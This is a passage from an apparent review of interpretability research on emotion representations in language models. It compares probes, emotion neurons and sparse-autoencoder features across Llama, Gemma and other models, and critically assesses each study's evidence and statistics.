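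They averaged each description's activations over all its tokens, which gave 3,072 numbers at each of 29 levels (the token embeddings and 28 layers). They trained separate probes at each level on 80% of the descriptions. They chose $\lambda$ and the best layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training data and testing on the remaining fifth. They tested the chosen probes on the other 800 descriptions only after making these choices.

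| Classifier | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest average activation | 52.1% |
| Dense probe on token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Sparse probe, layer 11 | 60.9% |
| Dense probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

The dense probe is 9 points more accurate than word counts, a difference of about 72 of the 800 descriptions. With a test set of this size, each accuracy has a margin of error of a little over 3 points, so the gap is probably real. But word counts alone achieve 83% of the dense probe's improvement over chance. The probe on token embeddings does as well as word counts, as expected, because averaging the embeddings discards word order and leaves little more than a word list. The model's layers add about 9 points to the accuracy of the embedding probe.

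This does not mean that the model mostly counts words, since a representation built from context would also get most of the easy cases right, where the wording makes the emotion obvious. Some labels are also near-synonyms, which limits the gap between the probe and word counts. In choosing between afraid and terrified, the probe scored 60.3% and word counts 61.4%, against 50% for guessing. Perhaps no reader could do much better, since writers may use either word for the same feeling. The probe did better than word counts on devastated against sad (75.5% to 66.7%) and on furious against grateful (98.0% to 87.5%). The seven pairs that Bollepally and colleagues list don't include angry against afraid, which would better show whether the probe detects anything beyond valence and arousal.

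Another way to control for vocabulary is to remove the emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares probes trained on keyword-rich text with probes trained on clinical vignettes that contain no emotion keywords. In all six model variants, probes trained without keywords transferred better to text with keywords than the other way round. The difference was about 11 points in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.5 to 3.6 points in larger models. So a probe trained on keyword-rich text may partly miss the signal that exists beyond the keywords.

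The nearest-average classifier labels single texts using averaging, the method behind emotion vectors. It scored 52.1%, slightly worse than word counts. Descriptions of the same emotion vary widely in other ways. The variation between the emotions' averages was less than a tenth of the variation within emotions, even at layer 13, where this ratio was highest. A probe can learn to ignore much of the variation within emotions.

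For the same reason, the angles between probe directions are hard to interpret. The weights for afraid and terrified had a cosine similarity of 0.446, but those for anxious and afraid had a similarity of only 0.079. The probes are trained to separate the labels, so low similarity may reflect that training goal more than any separation inside the model.

Bollepally and colleagues also measured the user's emotion in 200 replies that the model wrote when prompted to act as a medical assistant. Using averaged directions from layer 11, cosine similarity with the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the user's message to 0.125 in the reply. It fell most for furious and angry, and rose for grateful. A good reply to a furious user is usually calm, so the drop may be appropriate behaviour rather than lost information. The study covers only one model, and the preprint seems unfinished, with a placeholder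 in its supplement where a result should be.

### Dense against sparse

The sparse probe set 63.4% of its weights to zero and still scored 60.9%, less than 3 points below the dense one. For each emotion it kept between 858 weights (lonely) and 1,318 (afraid) out of 3,072. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that emotion information is distributed over many partly redundant numbers. The small drop in score suggests redundancy, and the hundreds of weights still in use suggest that the information isn't confined to a small set of numbers.

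The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Choosing $\lambda$ for accuracy made the sparse probe keep even weights that helped only a little. A much sparser probe might have lost only a few more points, which a plot of accuracy against the number of weights would show. The difference between the two probes is also small enough to be sampling error.

Distributed coding in this sense is compatible with anger having its own direction, because a single direction normally has non-zero entries in nearly all 3,072 positions. The comparison is evidence against a single position in the residual stream encoding anger, which there was little reason to expect, but it leaves open whether anger has its own direction.

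### Why the layer curves disagree

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, classifier accuracy rose from the embeddings to layer 11, though it changed little between layers 8 and 17, and declined towards the end. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), which uses a corpus of 400,000 utterances, also reports that emotion structure is present early and peaks before the final layer. But *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for emotions in the first layers of three Llama models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy in ten models rose until about the middle and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in the smallest Llama.

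Part of the disagreement comes from which tokens the probe uses. Di Palma and colleagues used tweets with six labels (joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise). Their best method took the mean, maximum and minimum of each activation value over all tokens and joined the three lists. A probe trained this way on layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.9%. When the probe used only the last token, the best accuracy was 68.9%, at layer 4. In the first layers, attention has had little chance to carry information from earlier words to the last token, while the pooled list covers every word.

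The pooled result from layer 0 may therefore be close to a word count. It is hard to tell, because Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and with two fine-tuned classifiers, but not with word counts. They also conclude that models represent positive and negative sentiment in later layers than emotions, but this result also depends partly on pooling. For one set of film reviews, the best layer in the 8B model was 14 with the last token and 3 with the pooled list.

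Tak and colleagues gave language models people's accounts of events that had made them feel one of 13 emotions (counting "neutral") and asked the models to name the emotion. The probe read the activations at the last token, just before the answer. Because the task is hard (other people agree with the writer's own label only about half the time), the researchers kept only the accounts that each model labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. In those accounts the correct label is also the model's next word, so a probe can score well by detecting the coming answer. The probe's accuracy across layers may therefore show where the model settles on its answer rather than where it first represents the emotion. In the smallest Llama, a nonlinear probe did considerably better than the linear one in the early layers, so some emotion information was already present there in a nonlinear form.

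In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) suspected that prompts and datasets explained the conflict. They trained last-token probes on several datasets, including the tweets and the event accounts, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. The table lists their results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of the other studies.

| Study | Text | What the probe reads | Best accuracy | Layer |
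|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollepally and colleagues (3B model) | Situations, 10 labels | Mean over tokens | 63.6% | 11 |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Tweets, 6 labels | Mean, maximum and minimum | 86.9% | 0 |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Tweets, 6 labels | Last token | 68.9% | 4 |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Tweets, 6 labels | Last token, no instruction | 57% | 3 |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Tweets, 6 labels | Last token, instruction | 81% | 25 |
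| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Event accounts, 6 labels | Last token, no instruction | 73% | 16 |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Event accounts, 6 labels | Last token, instruction | 81% | 15 |

Adding an instruction moved the peak from layer 3 to layer 25 with the same model and tweets. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that later layers keep the emotion when the model is about to give it as the answer, and otherwise may replace it with whatever helps predict the next word. This would explain why some peaks are early and others late.

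As a control, they also wrote a longer instruction with the same intent, to match the length of a prompt with worked examples. On the tweets, accuracy with this instruction peaked at 58% and ended at 56%, about the same as with no instruction. This complicates the explanation, because asking for the emotion is not always enough to keep it readable at the last token. It isn't clear why the longer wording failed.

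Probe accuracy also depends on how plainly the text expresses emotion. On text that a language model wrote to evoke particular emotions, accuracy in the 8B model was already 89% at layer 3 without an instruction, and it reached 97% at a later layer. Both accuracy and the "best layer" therefore depend on the model, dataset, prompt and choice of tokens, so the figures in the table cannot be used to rank the models.

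### Emotion neurons

Neurons are a more natural place to look for a small set of units than the residual stream. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched for them in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using synthetic dialogues labelled with the six basic emotions. For each neuron $u$, they measured how often it was active on tokens from each emotion's dialogues, then divided by the total over all six to get shares $\hat{P}_{u,e}$. They then computed the entropy of the shares:

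$$H_u = -\sum_e \hat{P}_{u,e}\log \hat{P}_{u,e}$$

A neuron's entropy is 0 if all its activity falls on one emotion and $\log 6$, about 1.79, if its activity is spread equally over all six. Lee and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the 8B model, they counted 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear and 1,598 for disgust, with fewer for the other three.

A neuron with low entropy can still respond to more than one emotion. One that is equally active for anger and disgust and inactive for the rest has an entropy of 0.69. The counts suggest that such neurons are common. The model has 458,752 neurons of this kind, so the selected 1% is about 4,590 neurons, but the counts for the six emotions add up to 9,069. Each selected neuron therefore counts towards about two emotions on average. Lee and colleagues report an overlap of 48% between the anger and disgust neurons.

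They then switched off each emotion's neurons and asked the models to classify emotions. In the 8B model, switching off the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%, while switching off the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, switching off the surprise neurons cut accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, but switching off the disgust neurons hardly changed accuracy on disgust.

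When accuracy does not fall, Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons are compensating. The intervention may also change which label the model tends to give. A model that answers "anger" too readily does well on angry texts even if it is no better at recognising anger. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* that ordinary neuron masking produces counterintuitive results that make it hard to verify what neurons do.

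The selection may not be stable either. Maheswaran and Desarkar found roughly 100 to 200 emotion neurons per layer in each dataset, but only about ten per layer were the same across datasets. Some neurons were linked to a different emotion when the prompt changed, and some in early layers were linked to anger, joy and sadness alike. The evidence from speech is more favourable. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman compared four ways of selecting neurons in three audio-language models and reported causal evidence for emotion-sensitive neurons in all three.

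A few neurons may still have a large effect. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) computed an emotion score by projecting the last token's activation onto an emotion direction and summing over layers. Switching off the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer produced most of the drop in this score, and switching off as many as 128 added little. This result is compatible with the distributed coding that Bollepally and colleagues describe, because each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, usually spread over all of the stream's dimensions. A handful of neurons can therefore produce a direction that a probe needs hundreds of weights to detect.

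### A probe for lasting emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues caution against concluding too much from a successful probe. Their emotion vectors track the emotion relevant at the current token, but a speaker who was furious three sentences ago may still be furious while discussing the weather. They trained a probe for fifteen emotions to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a continuous record of such a state.

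The probe's accuracy on held-out examples was almost six times chance even for the lowest-scoring of five types of dialogue, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers found no evidence that persistent neural activity represents the emotional state of Claude's assistant character. The model may not need such a record, since it can use attention to look back at earlier tokens when the speaker's emotion matters.

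Both results can be true because training only adjusts the weights to separate fifteen labels in one collection of dialogues. If the frustrated speakers in that collection mentioned deadlines more often than the others, a probe could use deadlines as a sign of frustration. The held-out dialogues would share this pattern, so the probe would score well on them, but it would also respond to a calm document about project planning. The emotion is decodable from the dialogues, in the sense that some weighted sum of the activations predicts the label, but this doesn't show that the model represents the emotion itself, with a direction that is active when the emotion is present and inactive when it isn't.

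Bollepally, Di Palma and Tak and their colleagues each tested their emotion probes on texts from the same dataset they had used for training, so their accuracies don't resolve this problem. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right emotion for 44.6% of Di Palma and colleagues' tweets when asked directly and 56.1% when it reasoned first, while the best probe reached 86.9%. This gap may arise because the model fails to use information in its activations, or because the probe learned how this dataset assigns its labels, which the model can't infer from a prompt.

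A probe can also decode information that has little effect on the model's answers. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a probe that received only eight emotion readings per tweet distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy in the two Qwen2.5 models. Removing the emotion directions from the activations lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random directions to the same extent.

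Testing a direction on a different kind of text is a better check than testing it on held-out examples. Maheswaran and Desarkar computed directions from text written by a language model and applied them to people's accounts of real events. In Llama 3.1 8B, the anger direction identified the angry account in a pair 91% of the time, as often as a direction computed from the event accounts. The fear direction identified the fearful account 95% of the time, compared with 92% for one computed from the event accounts. Quirks of a single dataset are therefore unlikely to explain the results. The test is weaker evidence that each direction is specific to one emotion, because the other account in a pair could express any other emotion, and telling anger from happiness counted as much as telling it from disgust.

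## Finding single-emotion features with sparse autoencoders

Averaging and probing both start from a list of emotions that the researcher has chosen, and both return one direction for each emotion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without such a list. If a model has a separate pattern for fear, a good SAE may have a feature for it, and if the model has patterns for several kinds of fear, the SAE may have several features. The hard part is working out which of the SAE's thousands of unlabelled features per layer, if any, correspond to fear.

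### Three ways to search

A researcher can look for a fear feature by running labelled texts through the model and picking the features most active on the fearful ones. This also picks up features for the settings in which people tend to feel an emotion. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, searched Llama 3.1 8B this way, using short scenes they had written by hand. The top feature for boredom promoted the words "wait", "waiting" and "patience", and the top feature for excitement promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping", so neither is clearly about the emotion itself.

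The logit lens is a faster way to find features because it needs no text. A researcher can scan a whole SAE in seconds for features that promote "fear" and "afraid". But a feature can promote suitable words and still have an unexpected effect when used for steering. One of Presa and Oliveira's features promoted "comedy" and "comedian", and a language model rated this word list 10 out of 10 as a match for amusement. When they steered with the feature, two of three texts expressed embarrassment rather than amusement. Another feature promoted "beauty" and also got a perfect rating, but steering with it produced awe instead of appreciation of beauty.

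The logit lens misses real candidates too. The feature that most reliably made Llama write awestruck scenes promoted "atmospheric", "feeling" and "impact", none of which names awe. Features for emotion words that the model splits into several tokens are also hard to find this way. Gemma splits the French "tristesse" (sadness) into two tokens, so no single output token stands for it.

The most direct test is to change a feature's strength and see what happens. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. To set its strength to some value $a$ and leave everything else as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, the researcher replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

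$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(a - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $a = 0$ ablates the feature, and setting $a$ to a large value steers with it. Presa and Oliveira instead steer by adding a vector of fixed length along $\mathbf{d}_i$, regardless of the feature's current strength.

Ablation and steering also produce false positives. Ablating a feature the model uses to parse the sentence or interpret the question will disturb all its answers, including those about fear. Steering hard enough with almost any feature will make the model's text incoherent, and someone then has to judge which emotion that text expresses.

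### Six emotions in seven models

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, combine activation with ablation. They study seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and two sizes of Gemma 3 both before and after training as an assistant. Their 9,870 texts come from four datasets in which the writers reported which emotion they had felt. The labels are the six basic emotions.

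Shu and colleagues insert each text into a prompt that ends with "the emotion implied is:" and compare the model's logits for the six labels. At the prompt's last token, an SAE for each layer turns the activation into feature strengths. For each emotion, they keep the features that are most active on average over that emotion's texts. They then ablate these features one at a time and measure how much the logits change.

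A feature that matters for fear may matter just as much for sadness, so they also score how specific its effect is. Let $p_{i,e}$ be the share of feature $i$'s total effect that falls on emotion $e$. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 (one emotion only) to 1 (all six equally):

$$S_i = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{e} p_{i,e}\log p_{i,e}$$

If a feature has 90% of its effect on fear and 2% on each of the other five emotions, the fear term in its entropy is $-0.9\log 0.9 = 0.095$. The other five terms are each $-0.02\log 0.02 = 0.078$, or 0.391 together. The entropy is therefore 0.486, and dividing it by $\log 6 = 1.792$ gives a normalized entropy of 0.27.

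The score rises quickly at the low end, so even a fairly specific feature can score high. A feature that affects anger and disgust equally, and nothing else, scores 0.39. A feature with half its effect on fear and a tenth on each of the other five emotions scores 0.84.

Lee and colleagues based their entropy on how often a neuron was active, while Shu and colleagues base theirs on what changes when the feature is removed, which is closer to what we want to know. But the score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A feature that changes only the fear logit, by a tiny amount, scores a perfect 0, so a good score means little unless the effect is also large.

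They find an average of 251 features across eleven combinations of model and SAE, counting two SAE settings for each Gemma 3 model. The counts for the six emotions add up to about 291, so the average feature belongs to 1.2 emotions, compared with about two for Lee and colleagues' neurons.

| Emotion | Features | Average change in the emotion's logit when one is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 |
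| Fear | 34 | 1.04 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 |

Fear is concentrated in a few features with large effects, while disgust is spread over many features with small effects. If the other logits stay the same, ablating a typical fear feature divides the odds of the answer "fear" by about 2.8, and ablating a typical disgust feature divides the odds of "disgust" by 1.3.

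A model can have strong features for an emotion and still recognise it poorly. The average effect for surprise is slightly larger than for fear, yet these models recognise surprise worst. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, is 0.32 for surprise, compared with 0.42 for disgust.

Both the number of features and the size of their effects depend heavily on the SAE. For the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B, two SAEs that differ in how many features can be active at once yield 518 and 161 emotion features. Fear has 20 features with an average effect of 2.07 in the sparser SAE, the largest average of the six emotions, but 103 features with an average effect of 0.20 in the denser one, the smallest average. Someone using only the denser SAE would conclude that fear is the most diffuse emotion in this model.

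The result for disgust is more consistent. Disgust has the smallest average effect in ten of the eleven combinations, all except that same dense SAE, and fear is among the top two in nine. The contrast between fear and disgust is therefore probably real, though the pair of numbers for any one model is weak evidence.

Shu and colleagues measure at the last token of the prompt, so a "fear feature" may represent the word "fear" that the model is about to produce rather than the writer's fear. The probes of Tak and colleagues have the same problem. Shu and colleagues repeated part of their work with three other prompts, but all three also ask for the emotion, so the results can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

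### Overlap and subtypes

Anger and disgust are hard to separate, since people are often angry at what disgusts them. Shu and colleagues measure the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. For anger and disgust, the overlap is 0.12. With 40 anger features and 72 disgust features, that would mean 12 of the 100 distinct features are shared.

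The anger and disgust features are mostly different, but they tend to be active together. The correlation between the average strengths of the two sets is 0.48. Some of this probably comes from the texts. One of the disgust examples describes a fellow soldier's cruelty, which would make most people angry as well, so even a model with perfectly separate features should activate both sets.

The low overlap is weaker evidence that the emotions are separate than it looks, because the method favours features that mainly affect one emotion and is less likely to select one that affects anger and disgust equally. The correlation does not have this bias, and it suggests that anger and disgust are more entangled than the overlap implies.

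A small experiment posted on an online forum shows how this kind of selection can make emotions look completely separate. An SAE with 2,304 features was trained on a middle layer of Gemma 3 1B, using 24 stories that the model had written, two for each of twelve emotions. With all features included, the average patterns for different emotions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99. With only the features exclusive to each emotion, every similarity was exactly 0. The selection guarantees this result, because patterns with no features in common always have a similarity of 0. With two stories per emotion, many of the "exclusive" features may also reflect a plot or a character. According to the post, the main axes of the unprocessed activations resemble valence and arousal, which is consistent with the larger studies.

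Shu and colleagues also looked for subtypes within an emotion by grouping its features and listing the eight texts that activate each group most. In Gemma 2 2B, disgust divides into a physical kind and a social one. Texts about a spoiled pistachio, live worms and meat dropped on the floor activate the first group, while texts about a cruel soldier, a man who avoids responsibility for his family's suffering, and an obscene book activate the second. The split is not perfect, because people spitting in public appear in the social group, though spitting is arguably bad manners as well as unhygienic.

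Shu and colleagues report that joy divides into shared experiences and achievements, but their examples only partly support this. The "experience" group in Gemma 2 2B includes a trip to an aquarium and singing with a band, but also winning a race, winning a video game and a national team's victory. In Llama, a favourite team's win appears among the achievements. University admissions and exam results consistently fall in the achievement group, so the distinction may be a narrower one between good news about one's prospects and other kinds of joy.

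Disgust may be so diffuse partly because it has subtypes. If "disgust" covers two patterns with little in common but the name, each feature will matter for only some of the texts, and its average effect over all of them will be small. Shu and colleagues don't test this, but they could by measuring the effect of the physical-disgust features on the physical-disgust texts alone.

### Can the features improve recognition?

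If these features drive the model's answers, adjusting them should improve the answers. Shu and colleagues used 400 texts per emotion to learn a multiplier for the strength of each selected feature, without changing the model's weights. The average F1 score across the seven models rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Disgust improved most, from 0.42 to 0.68, and surprise rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

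The F1 score still rose by 0.08 to 0.13 in every model when the researchers removed texts with words or word pairs that strongly predicted a label, so such words alone do not explain the gain. The score also rose by about 0.05 on each of two datasets that the researchers had not used for training.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in how often the models choose each label rather than from better recognition of each emotion. With the three other prompts, disgust and surprise improved in all seven models, but anger got worse in four. In the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B, anger fell from 0.59 to 0.50 and sadness from 0.72 to 0.60, and the overall score dropped. Much the same pattern would appear if a model had answered "disgust" too rarely and the multipliers made it give that answer more often. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gain has this cause.

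### One feature at a time

Ablation shows that a model uses a feature when it labels emotions. Presa and Oliveira applied a stronger test, which was whether a single feature makes the model write with a given emotion. They called features that do this "gates". They worked with the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using one SAE of 131,072 features from near the middle of each model. They used a list of 27 emotions, including awe, boredom, nostalgia and envy, instead of the six basic ones.

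They first scanned the SAE for features that promote words for the target emotion, then had a language model rate the promoted words of the best candidates. Finally, they steered with the top few features while the model wrote short scenes, and five language models judged each scene. In the main catalogue of twelve emotions, each judge picked one emotion per scene, and a scene counted as a hit if at least three judges picked the target.

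In Llama they found a gate for all twelve. The gates work in noticeably different ways, as these examples show.

| Emotion | What the feature promotes | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | "embarrassment", "shame", "humiliation" | 4 of 5 |
| Boredom | "boring", "boredom", "bored" | 3 of 3 |
| Anger | "wrath", "glare", "demanding" | 5 of 5 |
| Awe | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact" | 3 of 3 |
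| Sadness | Mostly meaningless fragments | 5 of 5 |
| Horror | "-lessly", "-fully", "-fulness" | 7 of 7 |
| Satisfaction | "-fully", "-edly", "-ful" | 7 of 7 |

The features for embarrassment, boredom and anger promote words that name the emotion or something close to it. The awe feature seems to set a scene that later layers turn into an awestruck one. The horror and satisfaction features promote word endings, but they have the best results in the table.

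Presa and Oliveira suggest that these endings make the model more likely to write words such as "fearfully" and "contentedly". That can't be the whole explanation, because both features promote "-fully" but produce opposite emotions. Something else in the two directions must distinguish horror from satisfaction, and the logit lens doesn't reveal it. Results in other languages partly support the explanation based on word endings. The horror feature never worked with French, Spanish or German prompts, as we would expect if it depended on English endings. The satisfaction feature failed in German but worked in French and Spanish.

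A feature that promotes "wrath" may do little more than make the model use angry vocabulary. A feature that changes the scene, while later layers determine the words, is a better candidate for a direction that represents anger. Judges who see only the finished text would count both as successes.

### The confusion feature that wasn't

A search for an emotion feature can easily go wrong, as it did with confusion. Presa and Oliveira at first chose the feature that was most active on their confusing scenes. Steering with it produced no hits at any of four strengths, and they concluded that assistant training had blocked Llama from expressing confusion.

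The supposed block came from picking the wrong feature. That feature promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk", and steering with it made Llama write about people lost in cities. A scan of promoted words then found a different feature, which promoted "clarify", "misconception" and "confusion" and scored three hits out of three.

Even the new result needs some caution. As a control, Presa and Oliveira also steered with features they had picked without regard to emotion. One of these scored six hits out of seven for confusion because it made the text incoherent, and the judges called incoherent text confused. The real confusion feature needed a strength of 14, higher than any other in the catalogue of twelve, so some of its success could also come from damaged prose. The feature's vocabulary is the best evidence that it does more than make the text incoherent.

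The control also undermines the study's main statistical argument. Presa and Oliveira calculate that judges who answered at random would produce almost no false hits, and conclude that chance can't explain their catalogue. By the same calculation, a random feature would score six out of seven for any given emotion less than once in a trillion attempts, yet one of the two controls in that test did so. The judges were responding consistently to something other than emotion, rather than answering at random. A better baseline would be the hit rate of many random features at the same strength, which Presa and Oliveira acknowledge they did not measure.

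### Emotions that change with steering strength

Some features produce different emotions at different strengths. The Llama feature for appreciation of beauty scored three out of three at strength 8. At strength 14, the judges classed all three texts as confusion. A feature in Gemma that promoted words for sadness produced boredom at strengths of 400 and 800, and sadness only at 1,200. (The two models' strengths are not comparable.)

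Presa and Oliveira interpret these shifts as movement between neighbouring regions of the activation space. On this view, steering too far towards appreciation of beauty would cross into confusion. A simpler explanation for that shift is that strong steering damages the text, and the judges label damaged text as confused. The change from boredom to sadness is harder to explain this way, because the promoted words also suggest sadness. Boredom and sadness are similar in valence and arousal, so they may share much of their representation.

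Gemma's best sadness feature produced sadness at every strength from 200 to 1,200, but it is the only feature that Presa and Oliveira describe as this stable. For most of the others, a label such as "boredom" means only that the feature produced boredom at one strength.

A feature can also produce an emotion in a model's writing without being about that emotion. In Llama, the feature most associated with the assistant's stock phrases, such as "As a language model", also made the model write scenes of disgust. An experimenter who tested it only for disgust might have called it a disgust feature.

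### Two to seven texts per result

The catalogue's greatest weakness is its small sample sizes. Each result comes from two to seven seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in generating a text). Each of the twelve gates in Gemma's main catalogue is based on two hits out of two.

A feature that works only half the time would pass such a test about one time in four. If a researcher tries two such features at two strengths each, at least one of the four attempts will pass about two times in three. Presa and Oliveira tried several candidates and strengths for many emotions, so some of their perfect scores are probably luck. Seven out of seven is much stronger evidence, since a feature that works half the time would get that score less than once in a hundred attempts.

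Counting judgements instead of texts makes the evidence look larger than it is. For the fifteen emotions outside the main catalogue, each judge answered yes or no to whether a scene mainly expressed the target emotion. A score of 10 out of 10 in Llama means that all five judges said yes to both scenes. This shows that those two scenes were clear, but it is weak evidence of what a third would have been like. The study had no human judges, so we don't know whether human readers would agree with the five models.

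Of these fifteen emotions, twelve each had a single feature in Llama that passed. Disgust came close with 6 out of 10, while joy and adoration needed several features together. In Gemma, only interest, joy and anxiety each had a single feature that passed. Five other emotions passed partly, and seven failed.

Some of this gap may come from the question the judges were asked. Llama's steered texts use emotion words 1.9 times as often as Gemma's, which tend to suggest the emotion through the scene. When Presa and Oliveira asked whether a scene could plausibly evoke the emotion, Gemma reached 11 of the 15 and Llama 13. They also report 11 for Gemma on a stricter question, after trying more steering strengths and other kinds of features, but that total includes an envy feature that produced words for envy in incoherent prose. With prompts in other languages, Gemma's anger feature sometimes made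 the model repeat "angry" over and over, and the judges still classed the result as anger, so a Gemma feature can pass just by producing the right word often enough.

### Fear and disgust in both studies

Two models appear in both studies, but Presa and Oliveira used the assistant versions, while Shu and colleagues used the versions without assistant training. Presa and Oliveira's list of 27 emotions includes all six basic emotions. The table compares the results for fear and disgust.

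| Model and measure | Fear | Disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, number of features (Shu and colleagues) | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average effect of ablating one | 1.95 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "yes" judgements for the best single feature (Presa and Oliveira) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, number of features (Shu and colleagues) | 26 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B, average effect of ablating one | 0.70 | 0.11 |
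| Gemma 2 9B, "yes" judgements for the best single feature (Presa and Oliveira) | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Fear ranks ahead of disgust with both methods. One method removes features while a model labels other people's experiences, and the other adds a feature while a model writes fiction. The methods are so different that their flaws are unlikely to both favour fear, which makes their agreement stronger evidence than either result alone.

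The studies agree on the ranking but not on whether fear has a single feature. Shu and colleagues find 15 fear features in Llama and 26 in Gemma, across many layers. Presa and Oliveira's best single feature in Gemma accounted for less than half of the judgements. They also treat horror, which they define as dread, terror or panic, as a separate emotion with its own gate in both models. Most other researchers would count those scenes as fear, so on a list of six emotions Presa and Oliveira would have at least two fear features in Llama.

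Gemma's weak result for fear may also be due to the choice of layer. The SAE reads activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, and Shu and colleagues find that ablation has different effects at different depths. A later layer could contain a better fear feature.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

These studies assume that an SAE's features are meaningful units of the model. The main reason to doubt this is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several, as Templeton and colleagues found with a San Francisco feature. Emotion features seem to behave similarly. Presa and Oliveira found three features in Llama that produce calmness, each with three hits out of three, and two each for boredom, excitement and confusion. If a larger SAE would have found six for calmness, then whether calmness has "its own feature" depends on the size of the SAE.

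The extra features may be real subtypes, but nobody has yet shown that these subtypes reappear when someone trains a new SAE on the same model. Of the two boredom features, one promotes words for boredom itself, and the other seems to contrast boredom with entertainment. Physical and social disgust are another plausible case. However, researchers tend to find a meaningful difference between two features when they look for one.

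Comparing emotions within the same SAE is safer than counting features. Each disgust feature usually matters less than a typical feature for any other emotion. This holds in ten of the eleven combinations of model and SAE, even though the feature counts vary by a factor of three or more.

SAE size could still affect the comparison. For Gemma 2 and Llama, Shu and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 and 32,000 features per layer, and larger ones might contain the strong disgust feature that theirs lack. Presa and Oliveira's results make this less likely. Their SAEs were four to eight times as large, but the best disgust feature was still only a partial success in Llama and a failure in Gemma. They examined only one layer in each model, so larger SAEs might still contain a strong disgust feature in other layers.

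Critics also question whether SAEs are worth using when simpler methods exist. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, reported that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. In this test, a model has to follow an instruction while including a concept, such as baseball. Another model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with an SAE feature.

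Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that *AxBench* used SAEs badly, relying on existing feature labels written by language models and using one steering strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labelled data to choose features. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and measured the fraction of each post's tokens on which each feature was active. They looked for features whose activity matched a tag, kept those with a noticeable effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength of each one separately.

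With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each task, but it still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a good defence if the aim is to understand the model, but prompting is the better choice for someone who just wants angry text.

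SAEs were attractive mainly because they find directions without labels, but this method needs labels to pick the right ones. A researcher who has labelled angry texts could compute an emotion vector directly from them. None of the tags used here were emotions. The method also keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the results show what good SAE features can do, not what a typical one does.

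The closest comparison for emotions is Shu and colleagues' recognition test, in which adjusting SAE features gave an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a prompt with worked examples. On two further datasets, adjusting the features improved results but adding worked examples did not. However, the multipliers used to adjust the features were learned from 400 texts per emotion, far more than fit in such a prompt, so the test partly measures the effect of having more data.

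An SAE is therefore most useful for seeing what a label like "disgust" covers. Averaging all the disgust texts gives one vector, which would hide the difference between spoiled food and cruel soldiers. The SAE separated them even though nobody had labelled the difference.

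## How emotion features change from layer to layer

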